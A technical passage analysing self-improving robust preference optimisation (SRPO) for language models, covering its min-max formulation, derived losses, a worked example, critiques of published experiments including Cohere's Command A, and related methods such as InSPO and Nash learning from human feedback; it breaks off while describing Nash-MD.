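Choi and colleagues try to remove the dependence on the behaviour policy $\mu$ by changing the objective. IPO scores a response by its average result against responses from $\mu$. Self-improving robust preference optimisation (SRPO; ICLR 2025) instead bases the score on how much a second policy could improve the response.

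The method also has a practical motive. The response people would most prefer may not be in the data at all, especially if a language model wrote all the candidates. But every comparison pairs a worse response with a better one, and Choi and colleagues argue that learning to revise the worse into the better is easier than learning to write the ideal response directly. They argue against teaching revision through supervised fine-tuning on corrected drafts, because corrections are expensive to collect and the model may learn to produce the corrected answer from the prompt alone and ignore the draft.

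### Two policies with opposite aims

The generating policy $\pi(y|x)$ writes a draft $y$. The self-improvement policy $\pi_\dagger(y'|y,x)$ reads the prompt and the draft and writes a revision $y'$. At each prompt, SRPO solves

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi_\dagger}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x),\; y'\sim\pi_\dagger(\cdot|y,x)}\Big[p(y'\succ y|x) - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\dagger(\cdot|y,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|y,x)\big) + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

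The first term is the probability that raters prefer the revision to the draft. The self-improvement policy maximises this probability minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model's revisions. The generating policy minimises the same quantity, so it does best with drafts that even a good self-improvement policy could hardly improve. The generating policy's KL term has a plus sign because a penalty must increase the quantity being minimised. The reference for revisions, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|y,x)$, is the model before preference training, with the draft added to its prompt.

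The self-improvement policy receives the draft before it responds, so it can be optimised for each draft separately, and the best way to revise a draft doesn't depend on how often $\pi$ writes it. This makes the game much easier to solve than one in which both players move at once.

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) study the same game but allow a different KL weight for each player. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and a follower then responds. Pásztor et al. prove that the solution is unique if both weights are positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability.

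### Solving the game

Start with the inner problem. For a fixed draft, the self-improvement policy maximises an expected score minus a KL penalty, which is the RLHF problem with $p(y'\succ y|x)$ in place of the reward. The solution has the same form:

$$\pi_\dagger^*(y'|y,x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|y,x)\,\exp\!\big(p(y'\succ y|x)/\beta\big)}{Z^*(y,x)}, \qquad Z^*(y,x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|y,x)\exp\!\big(p(y'\succ y|x)/\beta\big).$$

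The self-improvement policy achieves a value of $\beta\log Z^*(y,x)$, which measures how improvable the draft is. $Z^*$ is large if the reference model can easily produce revisions that raters prefer to the draft.

The generating policy then has to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\beta\log Z^*(y,x)\big] + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

This is the RLHF problem again, with a reward of $-\beta\log Z^*(y,x)$, so

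$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{C(x)\,Z^*(y,x)}, \qquad C(x)=\sum_y \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{Z^*(y,x)}.$$

The behaviour policy $\mu$ appears in neither solution because it isn't in the objective, where drafts come from $\pi$ and revisions from $\pi_\dagger$. It is harder to recover these solutions from a dataset whose responses came from $\mu$.

Choi and colleagues write the outer solution in another form, which is easier to interpret:

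$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_\dagger^*(y|y,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|y,x)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the trained self-improvement policy leaves the draft unchanged, divided by the probability that the reference model does. A draft is good if training has made the policy more likely to keep it.

### The three-response example

In the earlier three-response example, raters prefer $y_2$ to the other two, but IPO and DPO switch to $y_0$ when $y_1$ dominates the data. The table shows the results of applying the SRPO formulas to the same preferences, with uniform reference policies and $\beta=1$. Choi and colleagues show only a chart of their trained policies, so the numbers are calculated from their preference matrix.

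| Draft | $Z^*$ | Revised to $y_0$ | Revised to $y_1$ | Revised to $y_2$ | Probability under $\pi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_0$ | 1.56 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| $y_1$ | 2.15 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| $y_2$ | 1.43 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

For the draft $y_1$, for instance, $Z^*$ is $(e^{0.99}+e^{0.50}+e^{0.75})/3\approx 2.15$. Since $y_1$ is the easiest draft to improve, it gets the lowest probability. The generating policy is about (0.36, 0.26, 0.39) for any $\mu$, so $y_2$ is the most likely draft whatever $\mu$ is.

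This is almost the same as (0.36, 0.26, 0.38), IPO's policy after training on uniform data. When $\beta$ is large, $\log Z^*(y,x)$ is approximately the average of $p(y'\succ y|x)$ over the reference model's revisions $y'$, divided by $\beta$. SRPO then behaves like IPO with the reference model's revisions as the opponents instead of responses from $\mu$.

The two methods differ more when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.1$, SRPO gives (0.13, 0.01, 0.87), while IPO gives $y_2$ a probability of 62% after training on uniform data and 25% after training on skewed data. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\beta\log Z^*$ approaches the highest probability with which any response beats the draft. The generating policy then picks the response whose strongest rival beats it least often. This is the minimax rule from voting theory, which always picks a response that beats every other one, if one exists. IPO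 and DPO instead follow Borda's rule, which doesn't guarantee this.

If preferences form a cycle, the generating policy can always be beaten. In the earlier example with three raters, each response loses to one rival two-thirds of the time, so with uniform references all three have the same $Z^*$ and SRPO gives each a probability of one third. The favourite no longer depends on $\mu$. But the self-improvement policy would tend to turn $y_1$ into $y_3$, $y_3$ into $y_2$ and $y_2$ back into $y_1$, so repeated revision would cycle through the three responses. Pásztor and colleagues regard this cycling as an advantage, because a user with consistent tastes can see all the plausible answers in a few samples and choose one. It is less attractive if the developer wants each revision to be better than the last.

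Revision can also make a good draft worse. At $\beta=0.1$ in the three-response example, the self-improvement policy keeps $y_2$ 82% of the time and otherwise replaces it with something that raters like less. The revision of $y_2$ beats the original only 46% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. After one round of revision, the overall probability of $y_2$ falls from 87% to 82%. This happens because the KL penalty pulls the self-improvement policy towards a reference that revises at random. Revision would do less damage if the reference model usually kept good drafts.

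### Turning the game into a supervised loss

A min-max problem normally requires training two policies against each other, with new samples at each step. Choi and colleagues avoid this as DPO does, by solving for the preferences so that the normalisers cancel.

Define the log-ratios

$$s(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}, \qquad s_\dagger(y'|y) = \log\frac{\pi_\dagger(y'|y,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|y,x)}.$$

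At the optimum, the inner solution gives

$$p(y'\succ y|x) = \beta\,s_\dagger(y'|y) + \beta\log Z^*(y,x).$$

The outer solution gives $\log Z^*(y,x) = -s(y)-\log C(x)$. Substituting this into the previous equation removes $Z^*$:

$$p(y'\succ y|x) = \beta\big[s_\dagger(y'|y) - s(y) - \log C(x)\big].$$

The same equation holds with $y$ and $y'$ exchanged. Subtract one from the other, and $C(x)$ disappears too. Since the two preference probabilities add up to one, what remains is

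$$p(y'\succ y|x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[s_\dagger(y'|y) + s(y') - s_\dagger(y|y') - s(y)\big].$$

The paper's theorem prints the two $s$ terms the wrong way round, but the training loss has the right signs. Unlike the similar equation in DPO, which assumes preferences follow Bradley–Terry, this equation holds for any preferences, including cyclic ones.

The dataset has winners and losers instead of probabilities, so the loss uses 1 as the target for the winner. Squared error makes this harmless, because with enough data the best prediction is the average of the labels, as in IPO. Up to a constant factor, the resulting joint loss is

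$$\hat L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\beta\big[s_\dagger(y_w|y_l) + s(y_w) - s_\dagger(y_l|y_w) - s(y_l)\big] - 1\Big)^2\Big].$$

A second loss trains the self-improvement policy alone. It comes from comparing a revision with simply repeating the draft, which raters would prefer to itself half the time by convention. Here $Z^*$ cancels directly, leaving $p(y'\succ y|x)-\tfrac12 = \beta[s_\dagger(y'|y)-s_\dagger(y|y)]$. The corresponding improvement loss is

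$$\hat L_\dagger = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\tfrac12 - \beta\big[s_\dagger(y_w|y_l)-s_\dagger(y_l|y_l)\big]\Big)^2 + \Big(\tfrac12 - \beta\big[s_\dagger(y_w|y_w)-s_\dagger(y_l|y_w)\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

The first squared term trains the model to replace a losing draft with the winner, and the second trains it to keep a winning draft.

The full SRPO loss is a weighted average, $\hat L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\hat L + \alpha\hat L_\dagger$, so $\alpha$ is the weight on the improvement loss. One passage in the paper by Choi and colleagues swaps the weights, but the theorem and the training algorithm both use this convention.

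### One model in both roles

The method uses one language model for both policies. The model acts as $\pi$ when it is given only the prompt and as $\pi_\dagger$ when it is also given a draft. For summaries of Reddit posts, Choi and colleagues insert the draft into the prompt under the heading "example summary".

Training then works as follows:

1. Start with a copy of the reference model.
2. Take a batch of prompts, each with a winning and a losing response.
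3. Compute the log-probability of each response with no draft, with the winner as the draft and with the loser as the draft.
4. Compute the same log-probabilities under the reference model.
5. Calculate $\hat L_\alpha$, update the weights by gradient descent and repeat with a new batch.

Training uses no reward model and no sampling. The main extra computation is in step 3, which needs six log-probabilities per pair where DPO needs two. Four of the six are computed with a draft in the prompt. Once trained, the model can answer directly or revise its own answer as many times as the developer likes.

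### Why the loss can ignore the behaviour policy

Unlike the game, the loss is an average over pairs from $\mu$. Its minimum can still be independent of $\mu$ because the self-improvement policy has a separate distribution for every draft, so it can match each pair exactly, however rare the pair is. A preference model can be independent of $\mu$ for the same reason.

The argument depends on the model using the draft. If the model ignores it, so that $\pi_\dagger(y'|y,x)$ is the same for every $y$, the improvement loss reduces to the IPO loss. The generating policy that minimises the joint loss is then IPO's policy, with the same dependence on $\mu$. Choi and colleagues describe this failure to use the draft in supervised training on corrections. Their loss discourages it, since a model that uses the draft can usually fit the preferences better, but the mathematics does not guarantee that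 a real network will learn to use the draft.

A network that uses drafts imperfectly would fall in between, and its solution would again depend on $\mu$ through the weights on the pairs. The proof rules this out by assuming that both policies can take any value for every prompt and draft.

The theorem allows any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, but if the two policies are separate, neither endpoint determines the solution. At $\alpha=1$ the loss doesn't include the generating policy. At $\alpha=0$ it doesn't include $\pi_\dagger(y|y,x)$, the probability of keeping a draft, so any generating policy that gives every response some probability can reach the minimum if the self-improvement policy compensates. In the three-response example, a generating policy that writes $y_1$, the worst response, 90% of the time can reach the minimum when paired with a self-improvement policy that usually replaces it. For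 any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, the improvement loss determines $\pi_\dagger$, and the joint loss then determines $\pi$.

Choi and colleagues ran their three-response experiment at $\alpha=0$. SRPO favoured $y_2$ with both datasets, as the theory of the game predicts, but the loss alone didn't guarantee this result, which must also have depended on where training started and the optimiser's path. Setting $\alpha$ to, say, 0.5 would have tested the theorem better.

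### Missing and rare comparisons

The independence result also assumes that $\mu$ can produce every response. If it cannot, the optimum is partly undetermined, as with IPO and DPO, but the consequences for SRPO are in one way worse.

Suppose $\mu$ never produces $y_2$. The data still determine the ratio of $\pi(y_0)$ to $\pi(y_1)$ under IPO and DPO, but not under SRPO, where the ratio depends on how much $y_0$ and $y_1$ can be improved, and so partly on how they compare with $y_2$. At $\beta=1$, if the self-improvement policy revises to $y_2$ at the correct rates, $y_0$ is about 1.4 times as likely as $y_1$. If it instead revises $y_0$ to $y_2$ 90% of the time and $y_1$ to $y_2$ 10% of the time, it fits the data equally well, but $y_1$ is 5.5 times as likely as $y_0$.

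Real datasets often have only one or a few pairs per prompt, so under SRPO the model must learn about other responses from other prompts, through the shared weights. This is true of every preference method, but it means that the theorem's conditions do not hold for a language model, even approximately, at any single prompt.

Having only a few comparisons of a pair is a smaller problem than having none. Choi and colleagues observed slightly different SRPO policies after training on the uniform and skewed datasets, which they attribute to finite data. Even in the skewed dataset, the estimate of how often raters prefer $y_2$ to $y_0$ has a standard error of only about two percentage points, and more data would shrink that error towards zero.

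### What the optimum still depends on

Both solutions contain the reference policy, and changing it can have the same effect as changing $\mu$. Suppose the reference model's drafts are uniformly distributed, but its revisions are $y_1$ 70% of the time and each of the other responses 15% of the time, whatever the draft. At $\beta=1$, the optimal generating policy becomes (0.38, 0.26, 0.36), making $y_0$ the most likely response. The skewed dataset caused the same reversal in IPO, but there the skew was in the responses from $\mu$ rather than in the reference model's revisions.

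Lowering $\beta$ brings the SRPO policies with the skewed and uniform references closer together. At $\beta=0.1$, they are (0.15, 0.01, 0.84) and (0.13, 0.01, 0.87), respectively. For IPO, lowering $\beta$ makes the policy more sensitive to $\mu$. The case for SRPO is therefore stronger at low $\beta$, and Choi and colleagues use 0.01 with real language models. But a low $\beta$ also lets the policy move far from the reference model.

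In the textbook recipe, $\mu$ is the reference policy. Switching to a different fine-tuned model still changes the SRPO optimum, because the optimum depends on the reference policy even though it doesn't depend directly on $\mu$. The theorem is more useful to a developer who keeps the reference model and reuses comparisons that another model generated.

Finally, the theorem doesn't cover new prompts, because each prompt has its own game and its own solution. Independence from $\mu$ only concerns training runs that share the same prompts and raters. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a model from Cohere, where SRPO was developed, states that independence from the sampling distribution "ensures greater generalisation and stability in varied deployment scenarios", but that doesn't follow. Whether learning to revise carries over to unfamiliar prompts better than learning to answer is an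 empirical question.

### InSPO, a related method without a second player

In *InSPO*, Li, Lan and Qi (2025; later at an ICLR 2026 workshop) also let the policy see another response. They object that the optimum of existing methods depends on the reference policy and on the scalarisation, the function $\Psi$ that converts preference probabilities into payoffs. Their reference policy also generates the compared responses, so their objection to depending on it covers what the SRPO paper says about $\mu$.

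Their ideal policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x),\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x,y')}\big[\Psi(p(y\succ y'|x))\big].$$

There is no KL penalty, and the policy can choose a different $y$ for each $y'$, so the best choice is always the response most likely to beat $y'$. Any increasing $\Psi$ gives the same choice, and so does any distribution of $y'$ that covers every response. In the three-response example, the policy would answer $y_0$ with $y_2$, $y_1$ with $y_0$, and $y_2$ with itself. This is SRPO's self-improvement policy as $\beta$ approaches zero, but InSPO has no separate objective for a policy that writes the first draft.

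The invariance doesn't survive in the method that Li and colleagues actually train. They add a KL penalty, which brings back the reference policy, and use a version of the DPO loss in which each response is conditioned on the other:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x,y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x,y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

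The derivation also relies on an assumption about preferences that *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* calls mild but that can be impossible to satisfy. In the three-response example with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, the probability that the policy answers $y_1$ with $y_0$ would have to be 3.3, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Li and colleagues' loss trains the model only with another response $y'$ in view, but in use the model answers without one. They treat $y'$ as privileged information, available only during training, and expect the benefit to carry over through the shared weights. This avoids generating a second response in use, but their theorem is about the policy that sees $y'$, which is not the policy users get. SRPO, by contrast, includes the policy without a draft in its joint loss.

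In models trained on UltraFeedback, adding the other response to DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.8% to 29.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model but left it at 40.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the Mistral model gained 7.6 points and the Llama model gained 2.7. Averaging the new loss with ordinary DPO, which trains the model without a second response, raised the Llama model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 44.1%.

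Li and colleagues trained the InSPO models themselves but used checkpoints released by other researchers as baselines, so the main comparisons are not fully controlled. They also didn't vary the reference policy or the source of the responses. The experiments therefore show somewhat better scores on standard benchmarks but don't test the invariance that motivated the method.

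## Self-improving robust preference optimisation in tests and in use

Choi and colleagues tested SRPO mainly on summarisation. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model with 7 billion parameters, on 116,000 human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained copies of this model with SRPO, DPO and IPO on the same 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained only a small adapter for each copy, so none of the policies had the unlimited flexibility that the theorem about SRPO assumes.

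GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human ones for 1,024 Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles. The articles came from XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. (The link in the paper leads to XL-Sum, a related BBC collection, so the scores may not be comparable with other results on XSum.)

### Summaries of news articles

The table shows SRPO's lead over DPO on the news articles, first for direct answers and then after each revision.

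| Revisions | Lead over DPO (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 15.2 |
| 6 | 14.9 |

GPT-4 preferred SRPO's summaries to the human ones 90% of the time after five revisions, compared with about 85% for SRPO without revision and about 75% for DPO. On Reddit posts, SRPO did best after four revisions, and its lead was smaller.

SRPO already has about two-thirds of its lead on news before any revision. The rest requires extra computation, because five revisions mean writing six summaries instead of one and reading the article each time. DPO and IPO received the same revision prompts but did not improve, which is unsurprising because they were not trained to revise. In the three examples Choi and colleagues print, DPO's revisions are identical to its drafts, and IPO's only change is the order of two place names.

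So the comparison after five revisions shows that models need training to revise well, but not that revision is the best use of the extra computation. A developer could instead sample six summaries from the DPO model and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. Kirk and colleagues found that best-of-16 sampling, which works this way, beat RLHF. Revision doesn't need a reward model, but the paper doesn't compare it with best-of-n sampling.

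The 10.5-point lead without revision is a fairer measure of the training method. It is far too large to be due to the chance selection of test articles. However, the paper's error bands don't cover variation between training runs, which is one of several reasons to treat the lead with caution.

Choi and colleagues used different settings for the methods. DPO had the settings from the original DPO paper, while SRPO's learning rate was twice as high. IPO had the same learning rate and $\beta$ as SRPO, and they report that changing these settings made little difference to IPO. They don't report a similar check for DPO.

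The win rates also depend on the human summaries used for comparison. SRPO's best win rate is 90% on news and roughly 87% on Reddit, even though it trained on Reddit, which suggests that the human news summaries were easier to beat. In one example, the human summary of an article about the Irish border has 21 words and SRPO's revised summary has 40. GPT-4 may have rewarded the extra detail, and the win rates are not adjusted for length.

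In the third printed example, the article is about a Welsh council that removed personal items from graves. SRPO's summary is accurate, but the DPO and IPO summaries both describe a court case over speeding points on a driving licence. Two models are unlikely to invent the same unrelated story, so the researchers probably matched these outputs with the wrong article. The mistake would have lowered the win rates of DPO and IPO only if it also occurred in the scored summaries.

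### Different prompts, same behaviour policy

Even if the lead is entirely real, it isn't evidence that SRPO's solution is independent of the behaviour policy $\mu$, because every method used the same training comparisons and only the prompts changed between training and testing. Only the three-response example varied $\mu$, and it didn't involve a language model.

Choi and colleagues say they expected a larger lead on news than on Reddit, because robustness matters less when the test resembles the training data. But the theorem doesn't cover new prompts, and the larger lead could have other explanations, such as overfitting. The models were trained for five passes over the comparisons, and a method that overfits more to Reddit would also lose more performance on news.

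### Which part of the loss helps

Choi and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with $\alpha$, the weight on the improvement loss, at 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

The model almost matched the best result with the improvement loss alone ($\alpha=1$). With the joint loss alone ($\alpha=0$), it fell further short and gained less from repeated revision. Combining the two losses helped a little, mostly on news.

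This result fits the theory poorly. At $\alpha=1$ the loss omits the generating policy, so preference training does not train the model to answer without a draft. Its direct answers can change only because the same weights produce both answers and revisions. Since nearly all of the gain remains at $\alpha=1$, most of it probably comes from learning to revise rather than from solving the game.

This doesn't rule out a benefit from independence of $\mu$, because the optimal self-improvement policy is independent of $\mu$ too. But a simpler explanation for at least some of the gain is that the model sees each pair twice, once with the winner as the draft and once with the loser, which gives it more varied training examples from the same 93,000 comparisons. InSPO, which also shows the model another response during training, improved on DPO in most of its tests.

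The poor result at $\alpha=0$ is less surprising, since the joint loss alone doesn't determine the solution when the policies are separate. But in the paper's chart, SRPO scores above 80% on news at every $\alpha$, compared with about 75% for DPO. Either the joint loss helps somewhat by itself, or part of SRPO's lead comes from differences in the training settings.

### Arena-Hard

Choi and colleagues also trained a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer general questions. They fine-tuned the base model on about 53,000 conversations, then trained it on 64,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. This time they tuned the settings of every method, which makes the comparison fairer than the one on summaries.

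The Arena-Hard test used 500 difficult prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and added two variants of DPO to the comparison. RPO also trains the model to imitate the winning responses. SimPO drops the reference policy and scores a response by its average log-probability per token.

| Opponent | SRPO's win rate, neither revised | SRPO's win rate, both revised once |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.7% | 67.5% |
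| IPO | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| RPO | 51.3% | 58.3% |
| SimPO | 63.1% | 74.9% |

With 500 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 2.2 percentage points. Without revision, SRPO clearly beat only SimPO. Its win rates against IPO and RPO were well within sampling error of 50%, and its lead over DPO is at most weak evidence of a real difference.

UltraFeedback should suit SRPO, since its responses come from many different chatbots rather than the model being trained. If independence from $\mu$ had large practical benefits, one might expect SRPO to have a large lead in the direct answers here. Its small lead is only weak evidence against such benefits, because $\mu$ was again the same for every method.

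The second column compares SRPO's revised answers with revised answers from models that never learned to revise. SRPO's results look much better in this column, but some of the improvement may come from the other models making their answers worse when they revise them.

The results against a common opponent support this. Choi and colleagues also compared every model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's post-trained version of the same base model. After one revision, SRPO beat Llama 56% of the time, and they report that it led DPO and IPO by 6 points. But if the judge's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, beating Llama 56% of the time and DPO 67.5% of the time would imply that DPO's revised answers beat Llama only 38% of the time, which would give SRPO an 18-point lead over DPO.

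The figures would be consistent if the 6-point lead were over DPO's unrevised answers. Revising would then have lowered DPO's score from about 50% to 38%. This is only a rough check, because the judge's preferences may not fit Bradley–Terry. Comparing SRPO's revised answers directly with DPO's original ones would settle the question. It would also be more useful to a developer, who has no reason to ask a DPO model for revisions that make its answers worse.

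Further revisions hurt SRPO as well. Its win rate against Llama peaked after one revision and then dropped significantly, although it stayed ahead of the other methods. Choi and colleagues don't explain why further revisions helped with summaries but not in this test.

One likely reason is that SRPO trains the model on only a single revision step, starting from drafts in the dataset. In use, the third revision starts from the model's own second revision, which may be unlike any of those drafts. Repeated revision can therefore itself create a response shift.

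Repeated revision may do less harm to summaries because they are short and can quickly stop changing. In the example about the graves, the first revision added the minister's reason for rejecting a petition, and the next four left the summary unchanged. Arena-Hard answers are usually longer, so each rewrite has more chances to introduce a mistake.

This makes the number of revisions hard to choose in practice. The best number was five for news, four for Reddit and one for Arena-Hard, but the researchers found these from the test results. A developer would have to choose the number in advance or use a separate judge to decide when to stop.

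### Related evidence from other groups

No independent group seems to have published a replication of the full SRPO method. The closest is *ARIES* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which combines SRPO's improvement loss with the DPO loss instead of the joint loss. This variation is useful because it keeps the training in revision but drops SRPO's robust generating policy.

The study also changes other parts of training. During supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to write the winning response from the prompt alone and from the prompt plus the losing response as a draft. After preference training, it answers new prompts and revises each answer several times, and these answers and revisions supply the preference pairs for the next round of training. Either a reward model chooses the pairs, or a rule makes the last revision the winner and the first answer the loser.

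Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows length-controlled win rates.

| Rounds of new data | Direct answers | Revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 32.7% | 50.2% |
| Two | 45.0% | 62.3% |

The final win rate of 62.3% is 27.8 points higher than that of iterative DPO, which also trains in rounds. Of this lead, 17.3 points come from revising at inference. The other 10.5 could come from the improvement loss, the change to supervised fine-tuning or the new preference data. Response length doesn't seem to explain the result, since the win rate without the length correction is almost the same, at 63.3%.

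Revision helped much more here than it seems to have helped SRPO on Arena-Hard. The reason isn't certain, because the benchmarks and training data differ. It may be that later rounds train on the model's own answers and revisions, which makes the drafts in training more like those in use. This would help if SRPO's later revisions failed because the drafts were unfamiliar.

Two other findings agree with those of Choi and colleagues. Models trained only with DPO struggled to improve their own answers and sometimes made them worse. And when Zeng and colleagues replaced the improvement loss with one based on the Bradley–Terry model, the results were about as good. They conclude that the benefit comes from training the model to refine answers, whatever the exact loss. If so, revision doesn't depend on SRPO's ability to handle preferences that violate Bradley–Terry.

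Experiments by Pásztor and colleagues on their Stackelberg version of the game suggest the same conclusion. They trained the leader, which drafts, and the follower, which revises, online with new samples and a preference model, whereas SRPO learns from a fixed dataset. They tested models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

The follower's revisions consistently beat the answers from RLHF and from a Nash policy, which comes from a game where neither player sees the other's response first. The leader's own answers were only about as good as the Nash policy's, so the advantage again appeared mainly after revision. Without further training, the follower could also improve answers from separately trained models, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to correct the leader's answers.

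Both studies provide evidence that training a model to revise is useful. Neither tests whether SRPO's solution is independent of the behaviour policy $\mu$, because neither varies $\mu$ while holding the prompts and judgements fixed.

### Use in Command A

Cohere used SRPO to train Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model released in 2025. According to the technical report, *Command A*, the developers tried four preference methods for instruction-following: DPO, IPO, SRPO and SLiC, an earlier method that also learns from pairs. SRPO did best across their evaluation tasks, so they started the later stages from a model trained with it.

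Cohere started from this instruction-following model to train separate experts in six areas, including code, safety and mathematics. It then merged the experts by averaging their weights, so SRPO influenced the whole model.

Cohere used SRPO again in the final stage, which it calls polishing. The developers first fine-tuned the merged model on the best of four sampled answers to each prompt. They then alternated between SRPO on a fixed dataset and online reinforcement learning. For most of the SRPO pairs, the winner was the response with the highest reward-model score and the loser was the one with the lowest. For mathematics and code, they paired correct solutions as winners with incorrect ones as losers.

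Cohere didn't use SRPO everywhere. For the safety expert, the developers chose IPO after finding that it performed similarly to DPO and better than SLiC. They don't mention trying SRPO there. For code and agents that use tools, they used a different method that can also learn from numerical rewards, such as the share of tests a program passes.

Polishing improved the model considerably. The table shows how often human raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-4o, counting a tie as half a win.

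| Prompts | Before polishing | After polishing |
|---|---|---|
| General | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Reasoning | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Code | 30.0% | 46.8% |

These gains can't be credited to SRPO alone, because polishing also included supervised fine-tuning and online reinforcement learning. The developers say alternating between SRPO and online training made the process more stable, because one phase could often correct a decline in the other.

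The comparison of the four preference methods would be better evidence, but the main text of *Command A* gives no scores for it. The main text also does not test the methods on prompts outside their training domain or on preference data from different models. Cohere's data would have suited the second test, because it included human rewrites and responses from several versions of the model. Cohere's choice of SRPO still shows that the method can work at a much larger scale than 8 billion parameters, and that a developer with several alternatives found it useful. No other developer appears to have reported using the full method in a released model.

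## Nash equilibrium policies and independence from the sampling distribution

IPO takes its opponents from the behaviour policy $\mu$, and SRPO replaces them with a second policy that revises each draft. Munos and colleagues had already proposed a different replacement, in which the opponent can be any policy at all. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, first trains a preference model and then looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time:

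$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[p(y\succ y'|x)\big].$$

In this game, two players each choose a policy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The game is symmetric, so both players can use the same policy $\pi^*$ at equilibrium, and each wins half the time.

In the earlier cycle, two raters out of three prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. A policy that always writes $y_1$ loses two-thirds of the time to one that always writes $y_3$, and every other fixed choice loses to another response at the same rate. The equilibrium policy writes each response a third of the time. Whichever response a rival writes, it ties with one of the three, beats one and loses to one, so the rival wins half the time.

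In the three-response example from Choi and colleagues, raters prefer $y_2$ to both alternatives, so the preferences contain no cycle and the equilibrium policy always writes $y_2$.

### The regularised equilibrium

Preference models are most accurate on responses like those in their training data, so Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[p(y\succ y'|x)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

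If the opponent's policy is fixed at $\pi^*$, the first player faces the RLHF problem with the win rate against $\pi^*$ as the reward. The closed form from RLHF therefore applies, and at equilibrium its solution has to be $\pi^*$ itself:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(p(y\succ\pi^*|x)/\beta\big).$$

This is IPO's solution with $\pi^*$ in place of $\mu$. It is a fixed-point equation, since $\pi^*$ appears on both sides, and Munos and colleagues prove that it has exactly one solution.

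The table compares the optimal policies for the three-response example with a uniform reference policy. Probabilities are in the order $y_0$, $y_1$, $y_2$.

| Method | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| IPO, uniform $\mu$ | (0.36, 0.26, 0.38) | (0.37, 0.01, 0.62) |
| IPO, skewed $\mu$ | (0.39, 0.26, 0.35) | (0.74, 0.01, 0.25) |
| SRPO, any $\mu$ | (0.36, 0.26, 0.39) | (0.13, 0.01, 0.87) |
| Nash equilibrium, any $\mu$ | (0.36, 0.26, 0.39) | (0.13, 0.04, 0.83) |

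SRPO and Nash learning are related saddle-point problems, and in this example they have nearly the same solution. SRPO gives less probability to $y_1$ because $y_1$ is so easy to improve. In the Nash game, $y_1$ is mostly compared with $y_2$ and is preferred a quarter of the time.

The equilibrium still depends on the reference policy. If the reference model generates $y_1$ 70% of the time and $y_0$ and $y_2$ 15% each, the equilibrium probabilities of $(y_0, y_1, y_2)$ at $\beta=1$ are about (0.20, 0.62, 0.19), which puts $y_0$ slightly ahead of $y_2$. At $\beta=0.1$ they are about (0.17, 0.13, 0.70). As with SRPO, a weaker penalty makes the reference matter less.

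### How Nash-MD finds the equilibrium

Repeatedly replacing the policy with the best response to itself never converges in the cycle with no KL penalty, and neither does repeated revision under SRPO. With some classical methods, a mixture of all the past policies approaches the equilibrium, but for language models that would mean storing every past model.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD (for mirror descent), avoids this by making the policy compete against a blend of itself and the reference policy. Each step has two parts:

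1. Form the blend $\bar\pi_t \propto \pi_t^{\,1-\eta_t\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta_t\beta}$, where $\eta_t$ is a step size.
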